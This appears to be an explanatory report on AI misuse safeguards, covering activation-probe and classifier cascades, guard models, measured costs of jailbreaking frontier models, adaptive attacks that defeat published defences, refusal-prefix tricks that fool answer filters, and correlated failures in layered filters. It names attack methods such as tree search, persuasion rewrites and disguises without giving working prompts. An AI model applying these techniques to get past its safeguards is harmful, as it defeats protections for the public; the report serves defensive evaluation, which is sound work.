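In an invented exchange with only three scores, −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the loss depends almost entirely on the 4. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has detected it in time, and the loss is only 0.03. With equal weights it would be 1.73, nearly all of it from the two low scores at the harmless start. If the exchange is harmless, the 4 is a false alarm, and the loss is 4.0 instead of the 1.4 that equal weights would give. This larger penalty suits a live filter, because one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

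In a test of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a filter fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes.

In Anthropic's final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an exchange classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of their scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

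### What improved, and by how much

The researchers tested four systems with both red-teaming and production traffic. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts, assuming that flaws turn up independently and at a constant rate.

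| System | Relative cost | Production refusals | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) |

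The reduction in computing is well established because it follows from the share of traffic that the probe escalates, which the researchers could measure on a month of real use. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computing as Claude Opus 4. That fits the earlier estimate, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The final system reduced refusals by about a third compared with the older design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design and ran it on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, compared with 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, but that is measured from a 0.38% rate that came from a different set of rules, in a small sample from an earlier year. The final system also refused more than the two intermediate systems did. All of these rates depend on the threshold.

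The evidence that the final system is harder to break is much weaker. Its flaw rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but that estimate is based on a single flaw, and the 95% interval easily includes the oldest system's rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

There is better evidence that exchange classifiers help in general. All three newer systems use them, and together they had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. If exchange classifiers made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

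Even this comparison is rough, because the tests changed between systems. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. From the cascade onwards, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Better-informed attackers should find more flaws, which may make the newer systems look weaker than they are. Paying less for narrow attacks could have the opposite effect.

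The time attackers needed doesn't clearly show which system is hardest to break either. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and these took 27 hours each on average, by the attackers' own reports. The only attack to match that against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk flaws in the cascade took 33 hours to find on average, and the one flaw in the final system took 30.

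A bounty programme can also miss attacks that other people find. No participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants found none in the final system either, but they sent it only about a third as many queries as they sent the cascade.

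### How other companies build their filters

The first stage of OpenAI's biology cascade checks whether traffic is about biology, not whether it is an attack. The share sent to the expensive second stage, a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner, depends on how often people discuss biology, including students and doctors. Anthropic's probe is designed to pass on only suspicious traffic.

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reads the written policy each time it makes a judgement, whereas Anthropic's classifiers learn their constitution only from examples. OpenAI can therefore change its rules without retraining, but the reasoning takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some launches, equivalent to adding as much as 19% to the computing used for everything else. This figure isn't directly comparable with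 Anthropic's 1%, because OpenAI uses the same tool for image and video generation and applies stricter policies, with more computing, just after a launch.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, a cheaper model, classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Luna, the smallest model in the family, did not get them. Like Anthropic's probe, these classifiers pass suspicious answers to a second check. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledged that they would also get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly warns that GPT-6 Astra's checks can interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

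Operators that build on someone else's model can download a ready-made filter, known as a guard model. OpenAI released an open-weight version of Safety Reasoner, in two sizes, that applies any written policy an operator gives it. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than these reasoning models, and it warns that their slowness and cost make them hard to run on all of a platform's content.

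*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off between accuracy and delay in models of about eight billion parameters. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Guard model | F1 score on requests | Delay per item |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, labels directly | 68.8 | 29 ms |
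| Qwen3Guard, labels directly (looser setting) | 83.7 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning first | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD, reasons without writing text | 82.8 | 57 ms |

Written reasoning made GuardReasoner more than ten times slower than Qwen3Guard, without making it more accurate on requests. Liu and colleagues' model reasons in its internal activity instead, and writes an explanation only when asked. All four models still make many mistakes. A filter with an F1 score of 83 and equal precision and recall would miss 17% of harmful requests. The tests cover many kinds of harm and include deliberately difficult cases, so these figures are of little use for comparing such a filter with Anthropic's much narrower one.

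*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe can do well in ordinary tests but fail on real traffic. The Google researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings guided the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main family of models. They trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but real prompts can contain whole software projects and run to a million tokens.

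A probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught nearly all of these attacks. But in a prompt of a million tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score high by accident, and one of these probes flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which resembles Anthropic's smoothing. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

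Google's experimental cascade lets the probe decide more by itself than Anthropic's does. The probe allows low-scoring prompts, blocks very high-scoring ones, and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a filter. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, which, by the cost formula, means sending Flash only about 2% of prompts. The error rate was lowest when Flash received about 8%, although the margins of error overlap.

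Neither part of the cascade was reliable when the researchers had another model disguise the harmful requests. Flash missed 21% of them and the chosen probe missed 42%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. A cascade can save a lot of computing, but the larger model can't catch a disguised request that the probe has already cleared.

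## How long do safeguards hold against expert attackers?

Most of the filter results so far come from the companies that built the filters, but outside testers have also measured how much work it takes to break commercial systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced models since 2023. In its safeguard tests, expert red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found one in every system it tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

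### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. A system counted as broken once a single attack made it comply with a high proportion of requests it had been trained to refuse. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

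AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biology is among the most heavily defended areas. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of harmful request, and sometimes a model answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

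Protection also differs between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a red-teamer says jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others'. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

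### A price in dollars

Expert hours are hard to compare because they depend on who the expert is and what they already know. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the same automated search against every model and estimating what it would cost an attacker. The FAR.AI team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same techniques.

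The team tried the attacks on requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they screened each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on all 72 requests in each area. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) supplies the $14,000 figure in this table of the July 2026 results:

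| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower limits. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a longer search might find one that works. AISI's seven-hour figure, by contrast, comes from an attack that worked.

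Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer assembled. The newer Grok 4.5 resisted all the attacks in biology, where the red-teamer's set had included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. In 600 answers checked by people, the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The graders also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

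Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security company, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 for an even chance of breaking Neon's safeguards and about 50 for Astra's. A single break is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's results.

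### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

FAR.AI's software sends a fixed prompt, and perhaps a scripted follow-up, without adapting to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because these cost too much to run at that scale, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

A fixed test tends to make a defence look more robust than it is. Developers can train on well-known attacks or block them individually, and a defence that stops every attack on a list may fail if someone rewords one. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to decide what to try next.

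In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of them from published papers. In the original evaluations, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the best ones to guide the next round. In the new tests, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

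Training against known attacks gave little protection. One defence of this kind, Circuit Breakers, failed every time against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Against another, MetaSecAlign, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

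The researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On the subset of defences where they compared people with automated search, the participants collectively broke every scenario, while automated search broke 69%. A person may therefore still break a defence that survives an automated attack.

These results don't transfer directly to Claude or ChatGPT. Most of the 12 defences were designed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will act against its user. The filters were mostly small models, and the attacker could see their confidence scores, which help far more than a plain refusal in searching for an attack that works. Nasr and colleagues also assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take.

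### Adaptive attacks on Claude

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested fixed and adaptive attacks on commercial models. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, hate speech and child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks without a human expert.

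The study first appeared in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and replaced the three AI judges, one of which had approved nearly everything it reviewed, with five from different companies. At least four of the five had to agree that an answer was harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search: develops several prompts at once, using the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
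| Refinement: rewrites a prompt after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | not tested |
| Persuasion: rewrites the request once, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The last row overstates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks because it counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt, while a whole tree search counts as one. A fairer comparison is the share of requests that an attacker could get answered. The six disguises together succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5, assuming that each success was on a different request. Tree search's share was still about 8 times as high on Opus and 23 times as high on Fable.

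About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models worked at the first step, so a longer search would probably have added little.

Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it answered less often. Across the tree search and persuasion tests, Fable 5 returned text for 56% of attempts and Opus for 91%. Among the tree searches that got a reply, 9.7% succeeded against Fable and 10.1% against Opus. An empty reply prevents misuse as well as a refusal does, but if legitimate users also get empty replies, the score may not reflect that.

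Fable 5.1 appears to be easier to break than Fable 5, especially by persuasion. However, Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. On child safety requests, tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%).

The study didn't model production filters and monitoring, which Franco expects would make attacks succeed less often in real use. It also had no category for biological or chemical weapons, where companies concentrate their protection. This helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 even though Franco got hundreds of harmful answers from it. FAR.AI looked for a fixed attack that works on most requests in a heavily defended area, while Franco's software could write a new attack for every request.

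### Comparing open and closed models

Whether a test includes filters can also change how models rank. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced its Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests, covering harms such as cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. If it didn't count harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first.

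Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, including any filters, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined person would encounter, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. But the index can't show whether one model's trained refusals are better than another's, because two models with identical refusal training could get different scores if only one has a filter.

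One of the five tests checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones. For now, a high score is better evidence that a model resists casual misuse than that it resists an expert who adapts their attacks.

### What "hours to break" measures

The time or money needed to find a jailbreak is a price, and an attacker may have to pay it only once. A simple formula shows what happens next:

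cost per harmful answer = F ÷ n + c

Here F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, n is the number of harmful answers people get from it before it stops working, and c is the cost of each answer once the jailbreak is known.

Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour takes seven hours to find a jailbreak. Finding it costs $1,400 (F), and each answer then costs another 10 cents. If the operator fixes the weakness after 10 answers, the average total cost is about $140 per answer. If the expert posts the jailbreak online and people get 10,000 answers from it before it is fixed, the average falls to 24 cents.

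Sharing an attack spreads the work of developing it (F) over more uses (n), and automation reduces that work once someone has written the software. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated method that breaks the best-defended systems, so a shortage of skilled people no longer protects even these systems.

Operators can make attacks harder again by fixing jailbreaks quickly. Each jailbreak then works fewer times, and someone whose project takes months may have to find a new one after every fix. Banning accounts also adds work because attackers must keep replacing them. Neither measure works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

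The number of hours in a test does not measure n or how fast an operator responds. The roughly 30 hours that bounty hunters reported spending on each serious flaw in Anthropic's newer filters also measure only F. To estimate how much effort misuse takes in practice, a tester would need to know how long a jailbreak keeps working after people start using it, which none of these studies measured.

### Is a high price enough?

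AISI argues that safeguards can be worth having even if experts always break them. Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually be available without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay this. During the delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", people can use the same abilities for good and governments can prepare for misuse.

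Safeguards that are hard to break also stop many curious users and novices, who are unlikely to develop a new jailbreak themselves. Persistent attackers have to make more attempts, which the operator may notice. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

FAR.AI replies that attackers can choose another model. If several models can help with the same task, an attacker only has to pay for the one that is cheapest to break. In July 2026, raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $100,000 would have made no difference to an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. It would have mattered only for help that Fable 5 could give and less protected models couldn't.

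The time and money required are also small for the most dangerous attackers. Seven hours is one working day for an expert, and a state programme or a large criminal group could easily afford $14,000. Defenders also cannot count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. Some did so with Claude Opus 4, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

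Making safeguards harder to break is therefore most useful for abilities that only a few well-protected models have, and against people without much skill or money. That benefit may not last long. AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, an attacker can get the same help from it without breaking a filter.

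## Do filters catch what trained refusals miss?

Experts can get past refusals or filters alone, so operators use both, hoping that one will stop what the other lets through. How well this works depends on whether both fail on the same requests.

### The joint-miss calculation

A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it. For a model's refusals and one filter,

joint miss rate = share that the refusals miss × share of those that the filter also misses

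Suppose the refusals miss 5% of harmful requests and the filter, tested by itself, also misses 5%. If the two fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful requests, or 25 in 10,000. But if the filter misses 40% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, both miss 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, or 200 in 10,000. Testing the filter by itself would show a 5% miss rate in either case.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity using a correlation:

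joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example, a moderate correlation (ρ = 0.37) removes most of the protection that independence would give. The filter still cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2%.

### Filters that fail where refusals fail

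*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how often filters catch the requests that a model would answer. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to word each one indirectly, plainly and bluntly without changing what it asked for. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B received each version eight times and complied at least once with 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the plain ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

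Karne then ran seven filters on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of harmless chats. Four were guard models that read text. The other three read Gemma's internal activity. These are the results for the indirect versions:

| Filter | Reads | Caught, if the model refused | Caught, if the model answered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
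| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Internal activity | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Internal activity | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Internal activity | 66% | 24% |

Every filter caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The attention probe missed 55% of all the indirect requests, and Gemma answered 52.6% of them, so if their failures were independent, 29% would have got past both. But the probe missed 78% of the requests that Gemma answered, so about 41% of all the indirect requests got past both.

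Karne checked whether indirect requests are just milder ones that the model is right to answer, using the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 86% of these requests both found at least one answer harmful. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

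The overlap seems to arise because both Gemma and the filters treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal but leave its harm signal strong, which a probe can detect. Softer wording, however, weakened both signals in Gemma, as well as the harm signal in Qwen3Guard. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity by the average difference between indirect and blunt requests, without changing the text, the guard flagged 100% of the answered requests instead of 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests raised the rate to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to bluntness.

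The best single filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests, and combining filters did not lower that number. Each combination blocked anything that at least one of its filters flagged, but could flag only 1% of harmless chats overall. Under these rules, the best pair missed 163 requests, and all seven filters together missed 184.

Karne attributes this to filters missing the same requests, but the false positive limit appears to matter more. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both filters missed the same request more often than they would have if their misses were independent, but never by more than about 13%. To keep the combined false positives at 1%, each filter in a pair had to flag fewer requests than it would alone, which lost more catches than the second filter added.

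Retraining can reduce the shared weakness. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings, and its catch rate on new indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. The retrained guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples in the same three wordings cut that to 1.1%, with a catch rate of 89%. However, the guard then flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4%.

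### Answers that look like refusals

All seven filters checked only the request. A filter that also reads the answer could catch a softly worded question once the model starts giving harmful details. But some filters that read answers have learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added a short refusal sentence to harmful answers and left the rest of each answer unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine guard models and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. With the refusal at the start of the answer, WildGuard, the most vulnerable model, changed its verdict on 37.7% of the harmful answers in one test set. Neutral sentences changed its verdict on only 0.7%. On a second test set, with the refusal at the end, WildGuard's rate was 59.4%.

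The training data probably explains this. WildGuard's data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". Developers often collect safe examples from models that refuse and harmful examples from models that don't, so the data rarely includes answers that refuse and then help anyway. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers did much better, with rates of about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

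This weakness matters most when the model's safety training has partly worked. If a model apologises and then gives the harmful information, the refusal has failed, and the apology makes the filter more likely to fail too. Feng and colleagues added the sentences themselves, so their rates don't show how often models write such answers. When they switched off a small set of internal components in seven of the guards, without retraining, the average rate for refusals at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

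### Seven layers under attack

Attackers can look for prompts that get past all the layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two checks for unusual text, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's answers across altered copies of the prompt. They used an automated search to attack each safeguard separately, with 100 harmful requests and three independent runs.

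With no safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3% and the altered copies cut it to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no clear difference. A second kind of attack used a language model to rewrite the request. It got past the guard model 19% of the time with about one thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The strongest safeguard in one test can therefore be much weaker against a different kind of attack.

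Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that left out the guard model, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this correlation arose because some harmful answers were easier to get from Vicuna than others. Two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, and adjusting for how easy each answer was to get removed 71% of the average correlation between the pairs. The experiment can't show that any two designs share a flaw of their own. An operator faces the same joint miss rate whatever causes the overlap, but if the cause is the model, replacing one filter with another may not help.

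Testing the layers separately also made the stack look stronger than it was. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six layers other than the guard model together, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% against the best single layer. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates predicts 14%. Counting the requests on which all six layers had failed separately predicts 47%, because it accounts for layers failing on the same requests. On Llama-2 7B, which refuses more readily, 6.3% of attacks beat the six layers together, compared with 1.3% predicted from separate tests.

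The full stack reduced usability far more than it improved protection. Adding the other six layers to the guard model raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%, while successful attacks on Vicuna fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 100 harmless requests, the full stack refused 23 that no layer had caused the model to refuse when tested alone. Some layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, so their effects can combine in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

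The exact rates won't apply to commercial systems, because these models are old and small and a commercial operator would not accept a filter that refuses a quarter of harmless requests. But the same kinds of interaction can occur there.

### Layers that make different mistakes

Layers catch more of each other's misses when they work in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, models that can use tools such as a command line. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, or 10.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 6 times. This happened 29 times, so the second judge missed about half of what the first one missed.

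A list of 174 text-matching rules missed 75 of the actions, slightly worse than either judge. But it missed only 7 of the 59 actions that one of the judges missed, close to the number expected if their misses were independent. Judges from different companies shared about as many misses as judges from the same company, so buying a second model from another supplier would not have solved the problem.

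Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule list's own misses by 20%, counting requests for human review as misses, but the list caught nothing new when combined with any three of the judges. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud and related systems, an area the original list didn't cover.

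Probes and text classifiers can also complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe, which uses almost no extra compute, to the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than adding a second text classifier, which uses far more. The researchers chose the weight of each score using the same data on which they measured success, which probably makes all the combinations look somewhat more effective than they are.

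In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) similarly found that combining a probe with a language model improved detection, even when the language model alone did worse than the probe.

These results are compatible with the poor performance of Karne's probes, which read only the request and were trained on 3,000 general examples. Anthropic's probe also reads the answer, and it was trained on many disguised requests on a narrow set of topics. A probe can make different mistakes from a text classifier and still repeat the model's mistakes, particularly if it detects the same signal the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

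For an operator choosing a filter, accuracy on all harmful requests can therefore be misleading. Suppose again that a model's refusals miss 5%, and compare two invented filters:

| | Expensive filter | Cheap filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 1 |
| Misses among all harmful requests | 3% | 20% |
| Misses among requests the model would answer | 50% | 20% |
| Joint miss rate with refusals | 2.5% | 1.0% |

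The expensive filter scores far better in a standard test, but the model's refusals already stop most of what it catches. When combined with those refusals, the cheap filter lets through less than half as much harm as the expensive one, at a hundredth of the cost. Real price differences can be larger. Kramár and colleagues estimate that Google's probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check. The cheap filter would lose its advantage if it flagged many more harmless requests, so a fair comparison holds the false positive rate equal.

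### What an operator would have to measure

Separate scores for refusals and filters aren't enough to calculate the joint miss rate. An operator would have to run harmful requests through the model with its filters off, several times each because answers vary, and identify the requests that get a harmful answer. The filter's miss rate on that group is the second number in the formula. The operator would need to repeat the measurement after updating the model, since a new version may fail on different requests.

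The complete stack needs its own test against attackers who use more than one method to try to beat all the layers together. Running the same attacks without the filters shows how much of the overlap comes from requests that the model answers easily. The operator also has to send harmless traffic through the stack and compare the stack with the best single layer at the same false positive rate.

The better a model's refusals are, the harder it is to measure whether a filter catches what they miss. If refusals miss 5% of 1,000 harmful test requests, the operator has only 50 on which to test the filter. If the filter misses 40% of those, the result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 28% to 54%. If refusals miss only 0.5%, the operator needs 10,000 harmful requests to get 50 for the filter test. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with Llama-2, where too few attacks succeeded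 to estimate the correlations reliably.

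## What changes when a model answers billions of requests?

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and they would send far more requests in a day than any such test contains. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen every day in use.

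### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same probability p of getting a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, then in n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by sending five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first recorded each model's answer when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers with the usual randomness.

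| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labeled which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate too. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

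More generally, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that average success usually rises predictably with the number of attempts.

Rewording a request can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and some of the estimated chances rose by many orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

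An average failure rate is a poor guide to what one persistent person can achieve. Suppose that 1% of requests get a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the rest never do. The average failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 different requests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. But someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance, because 99% of requests never work. Rewording the request improves those odds by giving the person more chances to find a vulnerable one.

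A model that passes a large test without a failure could still fail thousands of times a day in large-scale deployment. After a million safe answers, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in a million, which would mean about 3,000 failures a day on a service that handles a billion exchanges daily. OpenAI has a new model answer past ChatGPT conversations, but according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur almost 5,000 times daily.

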